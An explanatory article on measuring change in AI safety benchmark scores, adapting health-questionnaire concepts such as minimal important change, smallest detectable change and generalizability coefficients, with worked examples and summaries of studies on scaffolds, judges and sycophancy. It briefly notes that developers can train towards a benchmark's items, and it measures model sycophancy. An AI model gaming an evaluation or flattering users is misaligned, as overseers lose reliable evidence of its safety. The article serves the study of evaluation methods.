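# Minimal important change and floor and ceiling effects in AI safety benchmarks

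## Safety benchmark scores and the vocabulary of measuring change

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how safely an AI model behaves or how dangerous its capabilities are. Developers run the same benchmark on successive versions of a model and compare the scores. When the score changes by two or three points, anyone who relies on the comparison needs to know whether the change is larger than the measurement error and whether it is large enough to matter. Health researchers have the same problem with questionnaires about pain, fatigue or disability, and they have developed tools for it. They call the smallest change in score that matters the minimal important change (MIC). Floor and ceiling effects occur when scores cluster at the bottom or top of a scale, so that the scale can't register further change in that direction.

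### From items to a pass rate

Each prompt or task in a benchmark is an item. The tester sends the item to the model, and a judge, which is either a program or a second model, decides whether the response passes. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of items that the model passes. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use a pass–fail proportion as their main or only metric.

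The running example is a hypothetical benchmark of 400 items, each a harmful request that a model should refuse. Version 1 of a model passes 268 items (67%), and version 2 passes 280 (70%). The gain of three percentage points is a net gain of 12 items, but the pass rates don't show how many items changed in each direction. Version 2 may have gained 12 items and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 28.

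Part of any such gain can come from the judge. In a small demonstration benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues found that a language-model judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. The task used graded ratings, which are harder to match than a pass or fail. Still, a gain of 12 items in 400 is 3%, well below the 23% disagreement rate. The judge's errors cancel in the comparison only if they shift both versions' scores in the same way.

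A pass rate also weighs every item alike. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Nor does the rate reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they take refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 95.1% on hateful or toxic content, which make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real queries. The products are roughly 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. Refusal rates less than three points apart thus go with a sixfold difference in estimated exposure. (The printed results for two further categories, violence and sexual content, do not follow from the formula.)

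People who cite a safety score usually want to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the benchmark's items. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, separates two inferences. If a model passes 430 of 500 items, one may estimate how it would do on more items of the same kind. Certifying the model as safe on that basis means inferring a hidden property, which psychologists call a construct. More items and tighter confidence intervals improve only the first inference. The same limit applies to any statistic of change, so a three-point gain on the benchmark may be real without showing that the model is safer.

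### Three kinds of safety benchmark

The meaning of a high score depends on what the items ask for. In a refusal benchmark, the items are harmful requests and a pass is a refusal, so a high score is good. Some refusal benchmarks instead report the complement, an attack success rate, for which a low score is good. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful behaviours, is one of these.

A second kind of benchmark measures willingness to answer harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A pass is a useful answer, so a high score is again good. Testers need both kinds because a model that refused every request would score 100% on refusal and 0% on willingness. In the invented example, the rise from 67% to 70% could come from better judgement about harm or from refusing more requests of every kind, and the refusal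 benchmark alone cannot show which.

Dangerous-capability benchmarks reverse the scale, so a high score indicates greater potential for misuse. Their items are tasks that would help someone do serious damage, such as exploiting a software flaw, and the model passes an item by completing the task. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models: GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, yet one may judge it less safe because it could assist with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

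The direction of a benchmark's scale determines whether scores bunch at the ceiling or the floor. As developers improve refusal, their models' scores approach the ceiling of a refusal benchmark. On a capability benchmark, weak models score at the floor, where a model that is nowhere near a dangerous skill gets the same score as one that nearly has it. The direction also determines which changes count as deterioration, and the smallest important deterioration may differ from the smallest important improvement. *Minimal important change (MIC)* (Terwee, Peipert and colleagues, 2021) reports that studies of patients have found such a difference.

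### The terms, and where they come from

The vocabulary developed around patient-reported outcome measures, questionnaires in which patients rate their own condition. Researchers used terms inconsistently, sometimes giving one property several names or using one name for several properties. This confusion prompted the COSMIN initiative (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments), whose steering committee dates from 2005 (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016, *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*). The committee ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer successive questionnaires and read one another's arguments between rounds. *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports that 43 of the 91 invited experts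 took part and that a proposal was accepted when at least 67% agreed. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues concede that such consensus, though it settles how terms are used, does not show that a correct answer exists.

COSMIN sorts its measurement properties into three domains: reliability, validity and responsiveness. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. For benchmarks, reliability is the share of the observed variation between models that reflects real differences between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. COSMIN's own definition uses the word "true", which only 56% of the panel accepted at first. Agreement reached 70% after the committee explained that a "true" score is the average over an infinite number of administrations. The term implies consistency but not accuracy, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time does not lower reliability. A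 generalizability coefficient (G) is a reliability estimate that separates several sources of error, such as judges, items and test conditions.

Measurement error is the part of a score that does not come from true change. The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses this error in points, as the typical distance between an observed score and the average score over endless repetitions. The smallest detectable change (SDC), which is calculated from the SEM, is the smallest difference between two scores that exceeds measurement error at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

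Responsiveness is an instrument's ability to detect a real change in what it is meant to measure. The panel first approved a definition that referred to detecting "important" change. It then removed the word because importance concerns how people interpret a change and the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Everyone who answered in that round agreed. The choice of definition can change whether an instrument is judged responsive. Mokkink and colleagues cite an earlier study that computed two statistics on the same data. The effect size, which measures how far scores moved, was a moderate 0.39. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate patients who changed from those who did not, was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

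Interpretability is the degree to which one can attach a qualitative meaning to a score or a change in score, and it covers what the panel removed from responsiveness. COSMIN considers it an important characteristic of an instrument but not a measurement property. MIC and floor and ceiling effects are both part of interpretability, as Abram, Middleton and colleagues (2017) explain in *Patient-reported outcome measures for patients with meniscal tears*, a review of knee questionnaires.

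Terwee and colleagues define the MIC for patients as a threshold of change within one person, above which patients perceive themselves as importantly changed. Since each patient has their own threshold, the MIC is the mean of these thresholds. For benchmarks, the MIC must be defined more broadly as the smallest change in score that matters by a stated standard of importance. An anchor is a criterion, independent of the instrument, that shows whether an important change has occurred. In health studies, it is often a single question asked at follow-up, with answers from "much worse" to "much better".

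Researchers often confuse the MIC, the smallest change that matters, with the SDC, the smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error. If the invented benchmark had an SDC of two points and a MIC of five, the three-point gain would be real but too small to matter. If the values were swapped, the gain would be large enough to matter, but nobody could be confident that it had happened. For this reason, *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) rates measurement error as sufficient only where the SDC is smaller than the MIC. Where nobody has defined a MIC, the rating is indeterminate, however precise the instrument is.

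Saturation occurs when the best models score near a benchmark's ceiling and testers can no longer tell them apart. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that estimates a model's ability together with the difficulty and discrimination of each item. Discrimination is how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An equivalence margin is a difference, fixed in advance, below which two scores count as the same for practical purposes.

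### From patients to models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, recommend using the methods of psychological measurement for AI but warn against giving models the tests themselves, because a questionnaire that works for people may not measure anything in a model. The methods also need some adjustment.

There are few models to study, and they are not independent of one another. Terwee and colleagues ask for at least 100 patients in a study that estimates a MIC, whereas an analysis of language-model abilities that Wang and colleagues cite had 29 models. Version 2 in the invented example probably began as version 1 with further training, and models from rival developers are trained on overlapping web data. Twenty-nine such models therefore provide less information than 29 unrelated patients, and a formula that assumes independent subjects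 will overstate the certainty of the results.

Retesting, however, is far easier with a model than with a patient. A patient who fills in a questionnaire twice in an hour remembers the first answers, and one who waits a month may have recovered. A model with fixed weights, run in a fresh session, has neither problem. A tester can give it the 400 items fifty times and average the results, which comes close to the "true" score of the COSMIN definition. But a developer can change a model without changing its name, so Yu and colleagues ask testers to record access dates, inference settings and the exact version of the judge. Repeating a test under identical conditions also captures only one source of error. Wang and colleagues note that, on personality questionnaires, reversing the order of the questions hardly affects people but can substantially change a language model's answers.

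The anchor is the hardest part to adapt. A patient can say whether the pain is better, and that judgement carries weight because the patient is the one in pain. A model can generate the sentence "I have become safer", but that is just another output of the system being tested, and any harm falls on other people. Someone else has to supply the criterion, perhaps from incident records or expert review. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the lack of a trustworthy external criterion as often the fundamental problem in this kind of validation. The lab's chapter also describes a hazard with no close parallel among patients. If regulators adopt a safety benchmark, developers can train towards its items, which raises scores without changing the underlying risks.

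Evaluators also have to choose the unit whose change they measure. In health research the unit is the patient. In AI evaluation it can be the model or the single item, and published studies differ. The invented example yields one change score, plus three points, if the unit is the model, and 400 change scores if it is the item. A tester who runs each item ten times under each version might find that one request went from two refusals to nine while another went from eight to three. The overall score can stay almost the same even when many items shift reliably in opposite directions.

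An SDC calculated for one unit does not apply to the other. Ramisetty, Kwon and Mohtadi (2015), in *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, similarly distinguish an SDC for individual patients from an SDC for groups, which is smaller because of averaging. A comparison between two developers' models corresponds instead to a difference between patients, for which Terwee and colleagues reserve the term "minimal important difference".

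### What existing benchmarks record

Most safety benchmarks supply little of the information these tools require. Setting a MIC requires a standard outside the benchmark, but only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) in the 2026 review explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but nobody has shown that users' exposure to harm has also halved.

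Estimating an SDC requires knowing how much scores vary when the model has not changed. The review counts 186 benchmarks (89%) that evaluate on predefined, fixed data, and warns that without documented sources of randomness, apparent improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. It does not make clear whether all 186 lack this documentation, so 89% is best read as an upper limit on the share with both fixed data and undocumented randomness. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends. They also found that 198 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty in some form, typically in a disclaimer. Only a limited amount of the work includes repeated runs or tests of reworded prompts, which would quantify that uncertainty.

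## Reliability of differences between models

Repeating a benchmark on one model shows how much its score varies by chance. A chance variation of two points matters far more when models differ by one point than when they differ by twenty. Reliability accounts for both the chance variation and the differences between models. It is the variance of the models' true scores divided by the variance of their observed scores. The observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance.

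The square root of the reliability is the expected correlation between observed and true scores. If both are normally distributed, the reliability also determines how often a benchmark ranks two randomly chosen models in the right order. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 ranks about 93% of pairs correctly, compared with about 78% at 0.58 and 50% at zero.

### Variance components and the coefficient G

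The coefficient G comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for behavioural measurement in 1972. The theory splits the variance of the scores into variance components, one for each source. Suppose that every model answers every item under several scaffolds, where a scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, breaks its task into steps or passes its output on for checking. Models, items and scaffolds each have a variance component, because some models are safer than others, some items are harder, and some scaffolds raise scores. Further components capture interactions, for example when one model does unusually badly on certain items or unusually well in one scaffold.

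An item that is equally hard for every model lowers all scores together and leaves their order intact. An interaction moves one model relative to another, so it counts as error in a ranking. For a single benchmark, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a generalizability coefficient of this form:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × item)/I + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(residual)/(I × S)]

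V is a variance component, I is the number of items and S is the number of scaffolds. The residual is the variance that the other terms don't explain, including chance variation between runs.

Each error term shrinks only if the tester adds more of what it involves, such as items or scaffolds. Suppose V(model) is 100 squared points, V(model × scaffold) is 60, and the terms that involve items come to 5.5 after averaging over 400 items. With one scaffold, G is 100/165.5, or 0.60. Unlimited items would raise G only to 0.63. Testing in four scaffolds instead divides the 60 by four and raises G to at least 0.83.

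The coefficient also depends on what the tester wants to rank. A company choosing between finished products, each a model in its own scaffold, would count the model-by-scaffold component as a real difference between products and move it to the numerator. The same data can then give a high G for products and a low G for models.

### Repeatable scores that do not separate models

If every model scores 97% on every run, agreement between runs is perfect, but the benchmark can't distinguish the models. A benchmark whose scores vary by three points between runs can still rank models that are thirty points apart. Hardy and colleagues note that existing work on agent reliability mostly tests whether a fixed system behaves consistently across repeated runs or reworded prompts. A system that passes such a test in one scaffold can still change rank when the scaffold changes.

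Repeat ratings by a single judge do not show how much different judges disagree. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to rate emotional-support conversations on ten-point scales. They estimated the noise between repeat ratings by one judge at 0.095 and the noise between different judges at 1.439, about fifteen times as much. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), so a judge's consistency with itself barely predicted where other judges would disagree with it.

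### When the models bunch together

Reliability depends on the models being compared as well as on the benchmark. The sampling variance of a pass rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. On the invented 400-item benchmark, the variance is about 5.5 squared percentage points at a pass rate of 67% and about 0.73 at 97%.

| Average pass rate | Standard deviation of true scores | Sampling variance (squared points) | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
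|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 10 points | 5.5 | 0.95 | 93% |
| 67% | 1 point | 5.5 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 97% | 1 point | 0.73 | 0.58 | 78% |

Suppose that developers improve their models until the average rises from 67% to 97% and the spread shrinks from ten points to one. The typical sampling error falls from 2.4 points to 0.9, but reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.58 because the differences between models shrink faster than the error. With a one-point spread at an average of 67% (middle row), reliability would be only 0.15, so the smaller error near the ceiling recovers part of the loss. The tester would need about 5,300 items to get back to 0.95 at the new average.

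Psychometricians call this restriction of range. Because of it, a reliability coefficient describes a benchmark as used on a particular set of models, and a coefficient from two years ago may not hold for current models. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise testers to re-estimate reliability whenever the set of models being compared changes.

The figures in the table are somewhat pessimistic. The sampling formula assumes that each model gets a separate sample of items, but in practice all models usually answer the same ones. If half the sampling variance comes from items that are hard or easy for every model, that half cancels when models are compared, and the reliability of 0.58 rises to 0.73.

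### Changing the scaffold and the answer format

The fullest attempt to estimate G for safety benchmarks comes from a physician at Harvard. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models in their February 2026 versions: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same items in four conditions:

- a direct call, with no scaffold;
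- ReAct, a loop in which the model can reason and call simple tools before it answers;
- a multi-agent set-up, in which a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer and the first may revise it;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

The study used four safety benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817 items) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A set of 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. The remaining 500 items test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 responses.

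Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe in direct calls, 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent set-up and 68.6% under map-reduce. Part of the drop under map-reduce seems to come from the test itself, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the scaffold almost never passed the answer options on to the sub-questions. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA items, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 regained nothing.

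The averages also hide opposite changes in individual models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the overall rate by only 0.4 points, yet Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. In the formula, this is a large model-by-scaffold interaction, and it would distort any ranking based on one scaffold.

In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 matched items, 160 of them from the safety benchmarks, both as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended ones. From the multiple-choice to the open-ended format, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test used as a control, the score fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

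The gaps between multiple-choice and open-ended results reflect both format and scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. In one condition, changing only the scoring rule, to take the last valid answer in a response instead of the first, raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%.

The format also changed which model ranked first on sycophancy. The table gives the share of non-sycophantic answers, alongside the results from the main study's direct calls.

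| Model | Main study, multiple-choice (about 500 items) | Format experiment, multiple-choice (70 items) | Format experiment, open-ended (70 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form. DeepSeek and Mistral also swapped places, but Llama 4 was last in both. Format alone is less likely to explain these changes because Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points in the main study, which also used multiple-choice questions. The experiment used fewer items and put half of its responses through an extra aggregation step, and either difference could have contributed to GPT-5.2's lead.

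On BBQ, the five models scored from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple-choice form and bunched near the ceiling in open-ended form, from 97.5% to 100%. Each rate rests on 120 responses, so the entire open-ended range amounts to three answers. But sampling error was also smaller in open-ended form. By the binomial formula, chance would account for about two-thirds of the observed variance in either format, which leaves a reliability of roughly a third. With five models this is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that 60 items were too few to separate the models even before their scores reached the ceiling. The main study's 800 BBQ items separate the models better, with a typical sampling error of about one point against a range of 6.6 points in direct calls.

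### A coefficient between 0.000 and 0.879

Gringras then estimated how reliably a single composite score, averaged over the four benchmarks and four conditions, would rank the models. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras put this reliability (G) at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concluded that no composite safety index had any reliability. The later paper gives 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

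The revision followed the discovery that the provider had served 2,000 of the responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all on the sycophancy benchmark. In the post, "Gemini" resisted sycophancy in only 6.0% of direct calls, the lowest rate of the six models, whereas the real Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to 89.6% of direct calls on the other three benchmarks. Combining two models' results under one name can produce high scores on some benchmarks and a very low score on another, which pushes the estimated difference between models in overall safety towards zero. Gringras removed the faulty records and left Gemini out of the calculation because it no longer had sycophancy scores. The analysis still gives 0.00 on the data from before these exclusions.

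The multiple-choice score on BBQ also changed, from 83.0% in the post to 94.3% in the paper, which reduced the format gap from 16.2 points to 4.8. The paper does not explain the difference. The post claimed that safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another, but the paper claims only that they depend on the benchmark.

The estimate of 0.251 has an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is compatible with opposite conclusions. At 0.000, the composite would order pairs of models no better than chance. At 0.251 it would order about two pairs in three correctly, and at 0.879 almost nine in ten. The interval is wide mainly because the study included only five models, and 60,000 responses do not make up for that. Gringras also tried other ways of handling the data. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gave 0.58, and a method that could keep Gemini despite its missing scores gave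 0.37, but both intervals again ran from zero to about 0.9. The data therefore show neither that the composite is reliable nor that it is useless. The post presented an estimate of zero as proof of no reliability, although its interval extended to 0.752.

For ranking models, the relevant comparison is between the differences among models, which explain 1.5% of the variance in individual outcomes, and the model-by-benchmark interaction, which explains 1.9%. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the models' relative standing slightly more than their overall safety does. The paper's headline figure, that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the choice of scaffold (15.1% against 0.5%), has less bearing on rankings than it may seem, because a benchmark that is harder for every model does not change their order.

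### Judges, tasks and scaffolds as sources of error

Gringras used the same main judge wherever a language model did the scoring. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined what happens when the judge varies. Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons and New York University, used version 1.0 of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark covering twelve categories of hazard. Four models each answered 36 demonstration prompts, leaving 141 responses after three refusals. A panel of three language-model judges rated each response as safe or unsafe.

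Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score. Judges' disagreements about particular responses (the item-by-judge interaction) contributed 16.7%, and their differing reactions to the wording of the prompt 12.4%. These three judge-related shares add up to 73%, and the total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed another 20.8%. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the variance was concentrated in the few borderline cases.

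These shares describe the uncertainty of one average score and are not a G for distinguishing between models. If every model faces the same judges, a judge who is strict with everyone lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, so the 43.8% would largely cancel in a comparison. The 16.7% for the item-by-judge component is more troublesome. Messing counts each pairing of a prompt with a model's response as an item, so this component includes any tendency of a judge to be harsh on one developer's model. The analysis does not separate this bias from ordinary disagreement over single responses. The sample is also small, and the results apply only to this panel of judges. Since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained.

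Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgements. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions, still with three judges, would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many judgements as one judge and one wording.

Scaffolds play a similar role in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with many steps. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. These benchmarks measure capabilities such as programming and web browsing, not safety. G ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a given scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

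Adding tasks would do little to close that gap. Even with infinitely many tasks of the same kind, G for models would rise by at most 0.097 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already had 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The limiting factor is the number of scaffolds, since each benchmark had only two or three. Having so few also makes the estimates uncertain. Hardy and colleagues calculated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, and for Online-Mind2Web the result was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. They show convincingly that more tasks cannot compensate for too few scaffolds, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish how much the scaffolds matter on a given benchmark.

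### A weak composite and its parts

A low G for a composite does not mean that the benchmarks in it are unreliable. A standard analysis of variance on the published sycophancy rates, for the five models in the four conditions, gives a G of about 0.92 for each model's average over the conditions and 0.73 for a single condition. This calculation, which is not Gringras's, holds the items and the format fixed and uses only five models. But it suggests that a benchmark can separate models well on its own property while the composite containing it has a G of 0.251. The result also depends on the range of models. Without Llama 4, by far the most sycophantic, the two figures fall to 0.84 and 0.57.

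The composite distinguishes the models poorly because they rank differently on different properties. In Gringras's analysis, the model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance, and the models' true composite scores had a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points. A model that resists flattery well may refuse too many harmless requests, and averaging the two scores hides that difference.

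Combining benchmarks can also improve reliability. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine agent benchmarks, instead of one, would raise G for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined estimate also matched the rankings on four held-out benchmarks better than a simple average did, although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models. For safety, Gringras projects that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would bring G only to 0.51. One plausible reason for the difference is that agent tasks draw on a shared general ability, which more benchmarks measure better, while bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal may have no comparable common factor. If so, G is low because "overall safety" is not one quantity, and adding benchmarks would not change that. Gringras recommends publishing a grid of scores by benchmark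 and condition instead of a composite.

A single benchmark can also have a low G, as Online-Mind2Web does. Hardy and colleagues point out that such a benchmark may still measure something important, and that the low value means only that its scores do not reliably rank the models being compared. Some uses of a safety benchmark do not involve ranking. If all current models refuse between 98% and 99% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, its reliability may be close to zero, yet a regulator could still use it to check that a new model refuses at least 95%. That check depends on the size of the error in percentage points, regardless of how much the models differ from each other.

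## Measurement error and the smallest detectable change

Reliability depends on the set of models that a tester compares, so it does not give the size of the error in one model's score. The standard error of measurement (SEM) does, in points:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. On the invented 400-item benchmark, at an average pass rate of 67%, reliability was 0.95 when the models' true scores had a standard deviation of ten points and 0.15 when they had a standard deviation of one point. The observed scores have standard deviations of about 10.3 and 2.6 points, and apart from rounding, the formula gives an SEM of about 2.35 points in both cases. The benchmark is equally precise for both groups of models, but it can rank only the group whose true scores are more spread out.

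The smallest detectable change (SDC) follows from the SEM:

SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

A change score is the difference between two measurements, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard error of √2 times the standard error of measurement (SEM). When nothing has really changed, 95% of observed differences fall within 1.96 of these standard errors of zero. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, recommend calculating the SEM from patients who answer twice while their condition is stable, because their repeated answers capture variation over time.

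Huang, Nagao and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility, responsiveness and validation of the Tampa Scale for Kinesiophobia*, calculated the smallest detectable change for 43 patients with a knee-ligament injury. The questionnaire measures fear of movement on a scale from 17 to 68, and its standard error of measurement (SEM) was 2.75 points. One patient's score therefore has to change by 7.6 points to exceed measurement error. For the group mean, the threshold is 7.6/√43, or 1.2 points. Both thresholds are larger than the study's estimated minimal important change of 0.8 points.

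### The threshold for a pass rate

A pass rate is also a mean, taken over items, and its SEM is given by the binomial formula √[p(1 − p)/n]. For version 1 in the running example, with p = 0.67 and n = 400, the SEM is 2.35 points and the SDC is about 6.5 points. Version 2 gained three points, less than half the SDC. It passed 280 items and would have needed about 294 for the gain to exceed measurement error. At a pass rate of 97%, the SDC falls to 2.4 points, but the most a later version could gain is three points.

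The binomial formula treats the 400 items as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states explicitly that a benchmark's questions are assumed to come from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The error then has two parts, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise is the variation in score between equally good sets of items, and prediction noise arises because a model's answer to the same item can vary from one run to the next.

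Rerunning the same items measures only prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers every time, and get 50 and 52 right. Repeating the test would always reproduce the two-point gap. But the number of correct answers varies with a standard deviation of about five from one sample of questions to another, so the gap is poor evidence that the second model is better. Testers can ignore data noise only if they care about just these items. That is rarely true of a refusal benchmark, whose items stand for all the harmful requests people might make.

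### Comparing two versions item by item

The 6.5-point threshold would be right if each version had answered its own sample of 400 items. When both versions answer the same items, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and most of that error cancels in the difference. The tester can take advantage of this by computing a difference for each item (1 for an item gained, −1 for an item lost, 0 for no change) and working out the standard error of the mean difference:

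SE = √[(share of items that changed − gain²)/n]

The threshold then depends on how many items changed. All four cases below have the same gain of three points.

| Items gained | Items lost | Share of items that changed | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3% | 1.7 points |
| 26 | 14 | 10% | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 28 | 17% | 4.0 points |
| 92 | 80 | 43% | 6.4 points |

If the versions disagree on 10% of the items, the threshold is just above the observed gain, and an exact test of 26 gains against 14 losses gives a p-value of about 0.08. The three-point gain is detectable only when fewer than about 38 items change. In the last row, the versions agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same pass rates would, and pairing brings no benefit. (The result is 6.4 and not 6.5 because it uses both pass rates.)

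Wang compared well over 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of a single model's score. In the running example, this rule of thumb gives a threshold of about 4.6 points, equivalent to about 22% of items changing. Successive versions of one model may differ on fewer items than that. The developer can count the changed items, but someone who has only the published pass rates must use the rule of thumb or the unpaired threshold of 6.5 points.

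Averaging repeated answers reduces the error further. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, asking each question twice cuts the variance of one model's score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest is data noise. Pairing removes much of that noise, so it helps to use both methods. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang puts the detectable difference for models near 50% at 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

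Averaging repeated runs lowers a safety benchmark's smallest detectable change only if some answers vary by chance between runs. Suppose that 10% of the 400 items differ between one run of version 1 and one run of version 2. If all of these differences are chance variation, averaging ten runs of each version lowers the smallest detectable change from 3.1 points to about 1. If each version answers every item the same way in every run, it stays at 3.1 points.

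### Items that come in groups

Pairing lowers the threshold, but related items raise it. Suppose that the 400 items are 40 harmful requests, each reworded in ten ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the ten answers contain less information than ten unrelated items would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

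Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the paired threshold rises from 3.1 to 5.9 points.

Miller calculated the effect on real benchmarks using Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, where 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The factor rises with both the size of the groups, which average about 16 questions on DROP, 10 on MGSM and 3 on RACE-H, and the correlation within them. Solving the design-effect formula for ρ gives correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the correlation varies this much between benchmarks, testers have to estimate it from their own results.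 *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the correction to comparisons among many models, but it assumes one common correlation, which is only an approximation when some groups contain near-duplicates and others don't.

Repeated answers to one item also form a group, so counting ten answers to each of 400 items as 4,000 independent observations would make the standard error too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore resamples whole items when it estimates uncertainty. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks, each repeated 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and at 12.4 the 13 repetitions of a task provide barely more information than one.

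In the same experiment, one change of wording had an estimated effect of 27.6 points, but the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so the data neither showed nor ruled out an effect of that size. The 34.9 is a minimum detectable effect at 80% power, which is a stricter threshold than the SDC. A true change equal to the SDC will produce an observed change above the SDC only about half the time. To be detected in 80% of tests, a true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the SDC. In the running example with 10% disagreement, that is 4.4 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points would require about 860 items with pairing, or about 3,800 without it.

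### Scores from a language-model judge

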